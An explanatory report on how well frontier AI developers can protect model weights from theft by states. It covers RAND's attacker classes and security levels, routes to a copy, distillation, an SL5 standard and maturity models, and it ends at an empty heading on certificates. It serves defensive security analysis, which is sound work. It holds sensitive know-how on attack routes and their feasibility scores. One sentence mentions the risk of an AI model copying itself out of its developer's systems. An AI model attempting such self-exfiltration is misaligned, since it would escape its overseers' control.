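# Assessing how ready frontier AI developers are to protect model weights from state theft

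## Model weights and the ways a state could take them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A large language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next word fragment, or token. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and during training the developer's computers run the model over vast amounts of text, measure how wrong each prediction was, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold nearly everything the model can do, so a copy of them is in effect a copy of the model.

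Frontier developers are companies that train models at or near the most capable level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, which lets them refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model on other machines and retrain it to stop refusing such requests, without the developer seeing any of this.

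Stealing weights is also far cheaper than producing them. RAND (2024), the US policy research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief avoids this expense and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers) and computers to run it. A capable thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

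### A file that leaves no gap when someone takes it

On disk, model weights are one or more ordinary but very large files. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes its weights for anyone to download. Its *Kimi K3*, the model's public information page, lists 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), and Willison (2026) noted in *27th July 2026* that the download is 1.56 terabytes, or a little over half a byte per parameter. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the same model would fill 5.6 terabytes, and one person can carry enough storage for either version.

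RAND expected the size of model weights to make copying them easier to spot or block. Copying 1.56 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. If hardware caps outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, the same copy takes eighteen days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious burden on legitimate use.

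Copying model weights leaves the original files in place and the service running. The only traces are whatever the company's logs recorded, so a developer could fail to notice the theft for years.

No one can undo the theft, either. A stolen model works without any further contact with its maker, and the thief can make more copies, so the company can't cut off access as it could by changing a stolen password. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, making this point about models that companies publish on purpose: "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". By 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A language model from Meta appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed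 a leak there. No public evidence ties either leak to a state.

### Where developers keep the weights

A commercial model's weights are harder to protect than a single locked file because the model has to run. RAND distinguishes five settings in which the weights need protection. During training, they are spread over a large number of chips, and snapshots are saved periodically. Researchers load finished models to modify and study them. Employees use models for the company's own work. The public service needs copies on many servers to answer requests that arrive through the API, the interface through which customers' software connects to the model. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. Each setting adds copies of the weights, and people or programs with a legitimate reason to read them.

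Much of the computing that uses model weights happens on other companies' property. According to Converge Digest, a trade publication, Anthropic spreads its computing over Amazon's and Google's custom chips, Nvidia processors, smaller cloud companies, capacity leased from a competitor, and custom builds of its own. This protects it against a shortage at any one supplier, but it also means that its own security team does not control every building where the weights could be stolen. Habryka, writing about Anthropic on the forum LessWrong, argued that weights can be no safer than the company whose computers hold them. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in cloud environments as everywhere else, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. The follow-up question in that exchange was whether Google, Microsoft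 or Amazon could extract the weights if their own senior executives backed the attempt.

### Routes to a copy

RAND lists 38 methods of attacking model weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against real systems of various kinds. The 38 methods fall into a few broad categories.

Remote intrusion means breaking in over a network, usually by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into giving access. In Operation Aurora, a campaign against leading US companies, including Google, intruders used targeted deceptive messages to reach trade secrets. The flaws that worry defenders most are zero-days, which attackers can use before the software's maker knows of them or has fixed them, so even a company that installs every update on the day it appears is exposed. When RAND wrote, a single zero-day sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so criminals could afford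 a few. A state may hold dozens. Chinese law, for example, requires people who find such flaws to report them to the government before telling the product's maker. Several layers of protection can stop an attacker who has two zero-days and still fail against one who has fifty. An earlier RAND study found that the median time between an attacker's discovery of a zero-day and its discovery by anyone else was five years.

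An attacker with stolen credentials does not need to break in, because someone using an employee's login is hard to distinguish from the employee. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber's systems by deceiving staff, and talked their way past the second login check that Uber required in addition to a password.

An insider is a person with legitimate access, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses it willingly or under coercion. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), could take its secrets without a zero-day because his job gave him access. A state can bribe or threaten someone already in place, or have its own agent apply for a job. Prosecutors have charged AI company staff with taking secrets. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

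A state can reach a well-defended developer through its suppliers. A developer's supply chain includes everything it buys or borrows from others, such as chips, cloud services, open-source code, contractors' work and even air conditioning. The attackers who stole customer data from the US retailer Target first compromised a heating and ventilation contractor, then used that firm's connection to Target's network. An AI developer's most important supplier is its cloud provider, because it runs the machines where the weights are used.

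Physical access covers any attack that requires being near the equipment. RAND's simplest example is a USB cable that sells for $180 and gives an attacker full remote control of the device it plugs into. The most extreme examples RAND lists are armed break-in and military takeover.

A state would probably combine several of these methods, and strong defenses against one do little to stop the others. Guards and encryption around the main copy of the weights don't protect a forgotten copy on a poorly secured server. A developer's security is therefore hard to judge from any single measure, which is one reason RAND sorts attackers into classes by their resources before asking what would stop them.

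### Weights, research ideas and distillation

"Stealing AI" can mean taking a model's weights, the knowledge of how to build models, or a large number of a model's answers. News reports and officials often don't specify which, but each loss has different consequences and calls for different defences.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better architecture, a way of cleaning training data, and a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. These insights are found in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable could be passed on in a casual conversation. Weights are easier to contain because a company can keep them on a few servers and forbid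 copies on laptops, but it has no equivalent rule for what an engineer remembers.

The two kinds of theft also bring different benefits. Stolen weights give a state a working model immediately, while a state can apply stolen insights to every model it trains from then on, provided it has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that certain insights may be more valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen it before its publication could have made all their later models much more usable. The categories overlap a little, since weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

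Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller sends the original model a great many questions, collects the answers, and trains a second model to answer the same way. The second model has its own weights and picks up some of the original's abilities, mostly those the questions tested. Developers often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use.

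In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, figures that Lawfare repeats. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes resellers running large networks of such accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

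In a joint advisory issued in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies sent their requests through ordinary APIs, cloud providers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

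The advisory describes only people asking a model questions and keeping the answers, not theft of weights. The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of models for that period includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. This looks like imprecise dating and doesn't undermine the broad charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

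Press coverage has further blurred the line between distillation and weight theft. When the White House made a similar accusation in April 2026, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) used the word "steal" in its headline, and Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign entities "cracking into" American networks. The Examiner article also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. Some of the confusion comes from the field's own vocabulary. RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks because it set out to cover mimicry of a model as well as copying.

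The difference matters for judging a developer's security. The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another. These measures would not stop an intruder who had reached the servers. A company could also guard its weights perfectly and still have its model's abilities copied through distillation, because it has to send answers to its customers. Six companies' success at distilling American models is therefore poor evidence that anyone could take the weights, though it shows how much some of them want the models' abilities.

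### Why a state would want the weights

A state that just wants a good model can download Kimi K3. A state would steal weights to get a more capable model than those freely available, and to use it unobserved.

Cyber operations are the clearest case. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models so that they can find and fix weaknesses in software, but Anthropic keeps the weights. A hostile state would not pass the vetting, but with stolen weights it could use the same models to find flaws in other countries' systems. It could also remove the model's refusals in other dangerous fields. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Amodei worries that capable models may quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons while defences take years to build. A state could also rehearse attacks in private against a model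 that its rivals' companies and agencies depend on.

Stolen weights have limited value because running a frontier model for many users takes a lot of chips, and the copy becomes outdated as the developer trains successors. A state might therefore value lasting access to a developer's systems more than any single stolen file, and it would have strong reason to keep that access secret. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of any publicly confirmed state theft of frontier weights is weak reassurance. The defences may have held, no capable state may have made a serious attempt yet, or a state may have succeeded without anyone outside it noticing. Assessing readiness requires evidence, available before an attack, that a developer could stop a determined state.

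## What readiness against a state attacker means

Readiness is the probability that a developer's defences would stop a specified attacker from committing a specified theft over a specified period. Calling a company "secure" without naming all three means very little, because changing any one of them can reverse the verdict.

Readiness depends on the attacker, since defences that stop every amateur may not even delay an intelligence service. It also depends on the target, because companies protect different things to different degrees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably guard its weights against ordinary state operations but its algorithmic insights only against opportunistic professionals. That developer would be badly prepared for a state that tried to steal its methods, even though its weights were well protected.

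A developer's chance of preventing theft falls as the period gets longer. If it has a 90 percent chance of holding off a top-priority Chinese operation for two years, and the risk stays constant, its chance of holding out for ten years is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The chance also falls with repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10 percent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 35 percent. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the true figure would probably be lower.

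Much of the discussion of weight theft uses terms from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study that lists 38 ways to attack weights. The study describes the attackers in detail and identifies the target as the weights of a frontier model. It is much vaguer about the probability that an attack succeeds, and its security levels don't specify a time period.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the attacker's people, time, money and starting position.

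| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited security skills | Days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access |
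| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 people skilled in hacking, espionage and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

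The classes describe operations, so one state can appear in two of them. The most capable countries can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. What "ready for a state attacker" means therefore depends on how badly the state wants the weights.

Insiders don't fit the scale well. A disgruntled researcher doesn't have the million dollars or the team of ten that the level assumes. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates only because the two cost about the same to defend against, though the defenses overlap only in part.

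The budgets also understate what states can do. An analyst might price a flaw in the Chrome browser at $500,000, but a state that already holds one pays very little to use it again. To show the scale of existing investment, RAND reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and that the Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. Most of RAND's analysis also assumes a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government wanted them.

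### How experts scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND included an attack method in its list of 38 if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that had never become public.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or verbal answers, so RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than averages.

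RAND scores each method from 1 to 5 by the chance that a single operation succeeds, in bands of twenty percentage points. A 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with common defences, plus any particular defence the method is designed to beat. Success means taking a step that brings the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 5 does not mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a frontier model.

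The feasibility scores rise steeply with attacker class. OC3 attackers get a 5 on only two of the 38 methods, deceiving staff and widening access they already have. OC4 attackers get a 5 on nine, and OC5 attackers on twenty. Placing an agent among job candidates scores 1 for OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Reaching into an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside, scores 2, 2 and 4. Military takeover, the least feasible method, still scores 2 for OC5.

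Some attack methods are open only to states. In its text, RAND counts eight methods that score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, but its published scores show nine. They include armed break-ins, secret back doors in security products, and side-channel attacks, which recover information from signals that equipment leaks, such as radio emissions. A company that has defended itself only against criminals may have no protection against these methods.

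RAND used the scores to assign defences to levels, placing each defence in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on the method it counters. This rule is generous to the defender because it treats a nearly one in five chance of success as negligible. An attacker who tries three independent methods, each with a 15 percent chance of success, has a 39 percent chance that at least one will work.

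The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about hacking than about espionage, suppliers or physical access. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers and methods that matter most in a state theft.

### Five security levels

Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class of attacker. In RAND's wording, an SL1 system "can likely thwart amateur attempts". An SL2 system "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", meaning attacks that take moderate effort or have no particular target. An SL3 system "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats", and an SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". The wording is weaker for an SL5 system, which "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the most capable institutions.

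RAND's security levels don't assign a probability to "likely." *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, criticizes a policy that cites the levels for this reason, noting that they define the attacker in people, weeks and dollars but would need probabilities to be fully quantitative. A developer could claim SL3 whether its system stops 55 percent of OC3 attacks or 95 percent. "Most" is just as imprecise, because a developer could thwart six out of ten OC4 operations and still have its weights stolen four times.

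RAND pairs each definition with a benchmark, a list of the measures it estimates are the minimum for that level. The lists are cumulative. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice, such as prompt software updates, hardware security keys and keeping weights off laptops. State attackers become the concern above SL3.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | A few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on outgoing data | A completely isolated network |
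| Access | Only through interfaces that resist copying | Special hardware at every external interface | Supervision for everyone |
| Buildings | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route in | No personal devices nearby; basic shielding against leaked signals | Most communication disabled in hardware |
| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Source-code audits for device hardware | In-house or exceptionally reliable suppliers only |
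| Testing | An elite outside team with access to designs and code | Repeated attempts to extract the weights | An active search for zero-days |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The main idea at SL3 is to assume that the attacker is already inside, so even authorised staff cannot read the weights directly. They can use functions that the security team has checked, such as one that takes in text and returns the model's answer. They can also work in a sealed room on an isolated network, or run any code they like on a machine that releases very little data.

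RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher for that last option, and at most 50 accounts. It also advises assuming that a useful copy might be a tenth of the model's full size, because a thief can compress the weights or take only some of them. For a model the size of Kimi K3 at two bytes per parameter, a tenth is 560 gigabytes. One dishonest researcher would need 47 years to take that much. An attacker who secretly controlled all 50 accounts would need eleven months, which is longer than an OC3 operation lasts but within the year that RAND allows for OC4. The quota would therefore protect well against one insider, but it might not stop a state unless monitoring caught the traffic.

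At SL4, the developer relies on hardware rather than software for protection at the most critical points. One such measure is confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted in memory and the processor decrypts it only inside a protected area that the machine's administrators cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. SL4 also includes organisational measures, such as vetting investors, occasionally testing employees' integrity, and giving the security team the power to refuse security compromises that other departments want.

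SL5 requires isolating the weights from the outside world except where they are used to serve customers. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve this, and it did not think off-the-shelf products could defend any internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

Experts disagreed about the upper security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Even where they agreed on which measures to list, they disagreed about which ones contribute most to security.

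### Judging an outcome by a list of controls

RAND defines a security level by which attacks it stops, but an assessor will usually judge whether a company has reached that level by going through the list of controls. Nobody has shown how often systems with the SL3 controls defeat OC3 attackers. RAND based the lists on expert judgement, gathered through rounds of consultation, and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

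Consider a developer that has applied every SL3 measure to its official copies of a model. Staff reach the weights only through approved interfaces. Fewer than 100 people have access, two people must approve each change to sensitive code, and an outside team has attacked the system and failed.

A few months earlier, before the new rules took effect, an engineer compressed the model to four bits per weight to try it on a cheaper chip. The result, a 1.4-terabyte file with an uninformative name, is still on a test server in an office laboratory. The security team looks for stray copies by searching the network for files that match the originals, so it misses the compressed version. A technician who maintains the server, angry about a missed promotion, works out what the file is and takes it home on a portable drive.

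The thief is an insider, clearly within OC3, who needed no zero-day, accomplice or money. The developer was technically in breach of SL3 all along, because SL3's list allows copies only in managed locations. But everyone involved believed that it complied, and they could have learned otherwise only by finding the file. RAND scores the theft of a less secure copy 3 for OC3 attackers, which means a 40 to 60 percent chance of success against an ordinary company. Large files are sometimes misplaced or exposed by accident. In one of the accidents RAND cites, Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023.

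A single gap can account for most of the risk of theft. If ten independent routes to the weights each carry a 1 percent risk, the total risk is just under 10 percent. Adding one forgotten route with a 50 percent risk raises the total to 55 percent. Halving the risk on each of the other ten routes would then lower the total only to about 52 percent.

A developer could also lack some of the measures RAND lists and still stop the attackers by other means, which RAND explicitly allows for. The lists are most useful for identifying companies that fall well short. A developer that lacks a listed measure should explain why, but having every measure is only moderate evidence that the attack would fail.

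### Turning SL5 into a standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's top security level into detailed requirements. Version 0.1, dated March 2026, was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier that brings together security staff from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators.

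The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the catalogue's text, fills in the blanks left to each organisation, and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue calls for two people to authorise certain actions but lets the organisation choose which ones. Thiergart and colleagues specify operations on the weights and on the keys that protect them, and require at least one of the two people to hold the highest internal clearance. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can see exactly what SL5 would add. They will also have to keep up with changes to the catalogue, such as NIST's 2025 revisions to the discussion of some controls.

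The design centres on an air-gapped network containing "Weight Enclaves", the only places where systems can access the weights directly. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only code that the organisation has tested and signed. Physical limits on outgoing data are meant to keep the weights inside even if every other measure fails. Anything too large for the limit has to be moved on encrypted storage devices. Researchers work in the wider network outside the enclaves, as do AI models running experiments.

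Version 0.1 draws on ten of the catalogue's twenty families of controls. Some examples give a sense of how demanding they are:

- Access control and configuration management cover who may do what and which programs may run. External data waits in a separate staging area until it passes screening.
- Under physical protection, only staff with the highest clearance may enter protected areas unescorted, and never alone.
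- Under personnel security, every position gets one of five sensitivity levels, and the organisation screens people again every 13 to 18 months.
- Under system acquisition, the racks that hold the weights need shielding that cuts stray radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion.
- Supply-chain controls require the inspection of components for tampering and counterfeits.

The remaining families in the draft cover device identification, programme management, communications and system integrity. The draft includes only measures that take years to prepare, so it omits incident response and audit logging. A company that met every requirement in version 0.1 would therefore still not reach SL5. Later versions will build on the US military's requirements for secret cloud data.

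The goal is for a developer to be able to implement SL5 by 2028 or 2029 within six months of deciding to, so the slow work on buildings, hardware and people comes first. A company can install software in weeks, but shielding should be built into the walls during construction. Chip designers take years to develop security features and have to include them before they finalise a design. Thiergart and colleagues give Nvidia's Blackwell chips as an example of the present gap. The chips' memory protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial systems of this kind are not designed to resist physical attacks. A company also needs a vetting programme, trained custodians and possibly new legal powers before it can give anyone the keys.

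The draft identifies several unsolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Encrypted links between distant sites may not withstand attacks by a top state, in which case developers may be unable to train a model across several data centres. The draft also has a wider scope than RAND's work, covering sabotage, research secrets and the possibility that an AI model might try to copy itself out, though it has no specific measures yet against self-copying.

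Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not reach that level alone. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Nevo proposes a two- to three-year US government programme covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. It would start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then build full-scale secure data centres.

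Like the Task Force, Nevo wants SL5 to be available but not used immediately, so that preparation need not slow AI development. Under the proposal, US intelligence and military hackers would also attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. This addresses the weakness of checklists because it tests whether attacks fail, the criterion RAND used to define the levels.

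### Can anyone keep a file in use from a top state?

Some sceptics think SL5 is impossible, and that nothing a developer does could give it an 80 percent chance of protecting its weights from an OC5 attacker for two years. They argue that a model can't run unless a chip holds its weights in readable form, and that all the people and machines around that chip must be trustworthy for years. The attacker has a thousand experts and decades of accumulated access, and needs to find only one mistake. Sceptics add that RAND's list leaves out standard espionage techniques, and that no company would accept the isolation it calls for.

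The history of espionage supports this objection. Intruders have breached US intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme, which had strong reasons to protect themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, also ranks securing weights against top-tier adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. It suggests hardware-enforced protection as an answer, but one that researchers still need to develop.

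One defense is to restrict how the weights file is used. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site that only runs finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically let data through in only one direction. It relies on mathematical proofs that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. RAND says operators could build such a site today with proven technology. Because the design requires limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

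This answers the objection only in a narrow case. It does little for a developer that is training its next model while serving millions of customers, and a sound design is not evidence that a system has withstood a state attack. But readiness does not require perfect protection. A developer that could not keep a state out for ten years may still manage it for two. If a stolen model loses most of its value once its successors appear, delaying the theft by eighteen months could be worth a great deal.

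### Can a company enforce the wrong policy perfectly?

Another complaint, based on experience with formal security schemes, is that they tend to treat security as the enforcement of policy, though a company can enforce a bad policy flawlessly. Worse, when a requirement proves too burdensome, organisations often adopt a weaker substitute and declare it equivalent. Sceptics see a hint of this substitution in RAND's SL5 list, which calls for a "completely isolated network" and then for strict limits on its external connections.

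RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, and so satisfies none of the SL3 interface options. A company could put such a tool on its list of approved software and enforce that list perfectly, yet everyone who uses the tool could still read the weights.

RAND defends fixed security levels on the grounds that general frameworks, which let each organisation set its own requirements, have led to very different ideas of what good security is. That may be tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but not when a theft would harm other people. RAND concedes, however, that a prescriptive list can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs.

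Realistic attacks by testers are the best safeguard against a wrong policy, because testers try to reach the weights as a real attacker would, regardless of the policy. RAND's lists include such tests from SL2 upwards, with harder tests at each level. The tests work well for criminals and insiders, whose methods a good private team can imitate. They are less useful for states because commercial testers cannot reproduce advanced state techniques, as Nevo points out. At SL4 and SL5, much of the risk of a wrong policy therefore remains unless a government lends its own hackers.

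### Why a level decays

A developer can drop a level without changing any of its controls, because attackers become more capable. RAND defines OC1 to OC4 mainly by people, time and money, and better tools let attackers achieve more with the same resources. OC5 assumes expertise years ahead of what is public, so that standard rises as public knowledge advances. RAND described its scores as estimates of feasibility at the time and marked seven of the 38 attack methods as liable to change very quickly: deceiving staff, cracking passwords and the five methods specific to AI.

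In 2024 RAND scored an OC2 attacker, a lone professional with $10,000, at 2 for finding and using a zero-day, and an OC3 group of ten people at 4. Since then AI models have become good enough at finding software flaws that Anthropic restricts its cyber models to vetted organisations through Project Glasswing. If a lone professional with such a model can do what took ten people in 2024, the OC2 score also rises to 4. SL2 defences, which do not assume that the attacker has zero-days, would then no longer stop OC2 attackers, and some SL3 measures would have to become part of SL2.

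Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws, so the net effect depends on which side moves faster. Nevo expects attackers to have the advantage for a while, because defenders have to evaluate, approve and coordinate before they deploy anything.

RAND did not include attacks on encryption among its fast-changing attack methods. It gave both OC4 and OC5 attackers a 3 for exploiting weaknesses in the encryption or authentication that controls access, but a new way to break a widely used encryption method would raise that score at once. The SL5 draft relies on encryption to protect links between sites, storage devices in transit and data moving between chips. It calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link, which protects against a fault in one product but not against a flaw in the encryption method if both devices use the same one. A state could also record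 encrypted traffic now and wait until it has the means to read it.

Some defences are much easier to update than others. A developer can replace an encryption method or patch a program within weeks or months, but it cannot add tamper protection to chips it has already bought. The buildings and chips that developers order now for 2028 or 2029 will face attackers with tools that no one could assess in 2024. An SL4 or SL5 rating therefore needs a date, and testers need to repeat their attacks whenever attackers' tools improve.

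## What security maturity models measure

A customer who asks a technology company about its defences usually receives a certificate, an audit report or a score. Many of the scores come from maturity models, which are graded checklists of how complete and routine an organisation's security practices are. These schemes are older and far more widely used than RAND's security levels for AI developers. Most of them don't specify an attacker, so even an accurate score can be of little use in judging whether a state could steal the weights.

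### From software projects to security programmes

Maturity models began as a way to choose software suppliers. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense was buying software that often arrived late and full of faults, and it couldn't inspect a program that a contractor had yet to write. It funded the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, whose staff proposed judging contractors by how they worked. Their Capability Maturity Model had five levels. At the first, success depended on talented individuals. At the second, teams could repeat earlier successes. At the third, they followed a process common to the whole organisation. At the fourth, they measured that process, and at the fifth, they used the measurements to keep improving it.

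Using process maturity to predict the quality of a contractor's work was reasonable for software because the buyer eventually received the program, and anyone could then check whether more mature contractors had delivered better work. Unlike programming errors, a state that wants model weights will seek out the least mature team in a company. If it succeeds, the developer may never find out that its maturity score was misleading.

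### Four ways of keeping score

The US Department of Energy first released the Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) in 2012, and companies in any industry can use it. The latest version, *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022), lists 356 practices in ten domains, such as access management, incident response and third-party risk. Each domain gets its own level from 0 to 3. At level 0, the organisation doesn't perform the practices. At level 1, it performs a basic set, perhaps only because a capable employee takes the initiative. Level 2 requires fuller practices, written procedures and adequate resources. At level 3, the organisation also has up-to-date policies, skilled people with clear responsibility, and a way to track whether the work is effective.

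An organisation reaches a level only if it performs every practice at that level and below, though "largely implemented" counts as performed. For example, a company at level 1 has some kind of list of the computers that matter most to its operations. At level 2, the list also includes computers that an attacker could exploit. At level 3, it includes every computer, and the company keeps it current.

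Employees supply the answers in a maturity self-evaluation. The Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self Evaluation Guide* describes a one-day workshop in which staff who know each domain agree on what the organisation does. In the earlier example, a complete inventory might have exposed the forgotten copy of a model on a test server. But if nobody at the workshop knows about the copy, they will sincerely report that the inventory is complete.

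NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a Cybersecurity Framework with four tiers: partial, risk informed, repeatable and adaptive. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Version 1.1* (2018) states that "Tiers do not represent maturity levels", although they resemble them in running from improvised reactions to routines that change with the threat. NIST intended the tiers to help managers decide how rigorously to handle risk, and encouraged moving up a tier when the reduction in risk was worth the cost.

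The current version of the framework (NIST, 2024) allows organisations to rewrite the tier descriptions or create their own, so one developer's tier 3 may differ greatly from another's. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the institute does not certify use of the framework or recommend a particular model for measuring its effectiveness. Auditors still tend to produce a maturity score. According to a book from the technical publisher Packt, they often borrow the scale of Capability Maturity Model Integration, the successor to the software model, although the framework was not intended for this. A developer that claims to be at "NIST level 3" should therefore state which scale it is using.

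The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) began in 2008 with a study of nine companies' software security programmes. Its researchers interview a company's staff, record which of more than a hundred activities the company carries out, and compare the result with other participants. The list consists of activities the researchers have seen companies do, whether or not anyone has shown that they prevent attacks. BSIMM could be a good way to find out whether one AI developer lags behind the others, but it sets no target, so the best of them would look good even if none could stop a top state attacker. It also covers only how companies build software, not risks such as bribed technicians and unshielded buildings.

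The US Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors protect government information, since their own assurances had proved unreliable. Each contract specifies the CMMC level a bidder needs.

| Level | Information at stake | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 simple safeguards | The company, every year |
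| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 requirements from NIST SP 800-171 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract, every three years |
| 3 | The same kind of information, in programmes that attract advanced attackers | Level 2, plus 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172 | The Department of Defense, every three years |

SP 800-171 mostly contains ordinary good practice, such as limiting access, keeping logs and training staff. SP 800-172 adds measures against advanced persistent threats, meaning well-resourced attackers who stay hidden in a network for long periods. Level 3 requires, among other things, a security team on duty around the clock, regular hunts for hidden intruders and penetration tests at least once a year.

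CMMC level 3 is the only grade in these four schemes that specifically addresses state-like attackers, but a company passes by having the required controls, and assessors don't have to show that those controls would stop a state. CMMC also protects the government's information, while a commercial model's weights belong to the developer. So a developer could earn level 3 for a small network that handles defence work and keep its weights outside that network.

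### Certificates and audit reports

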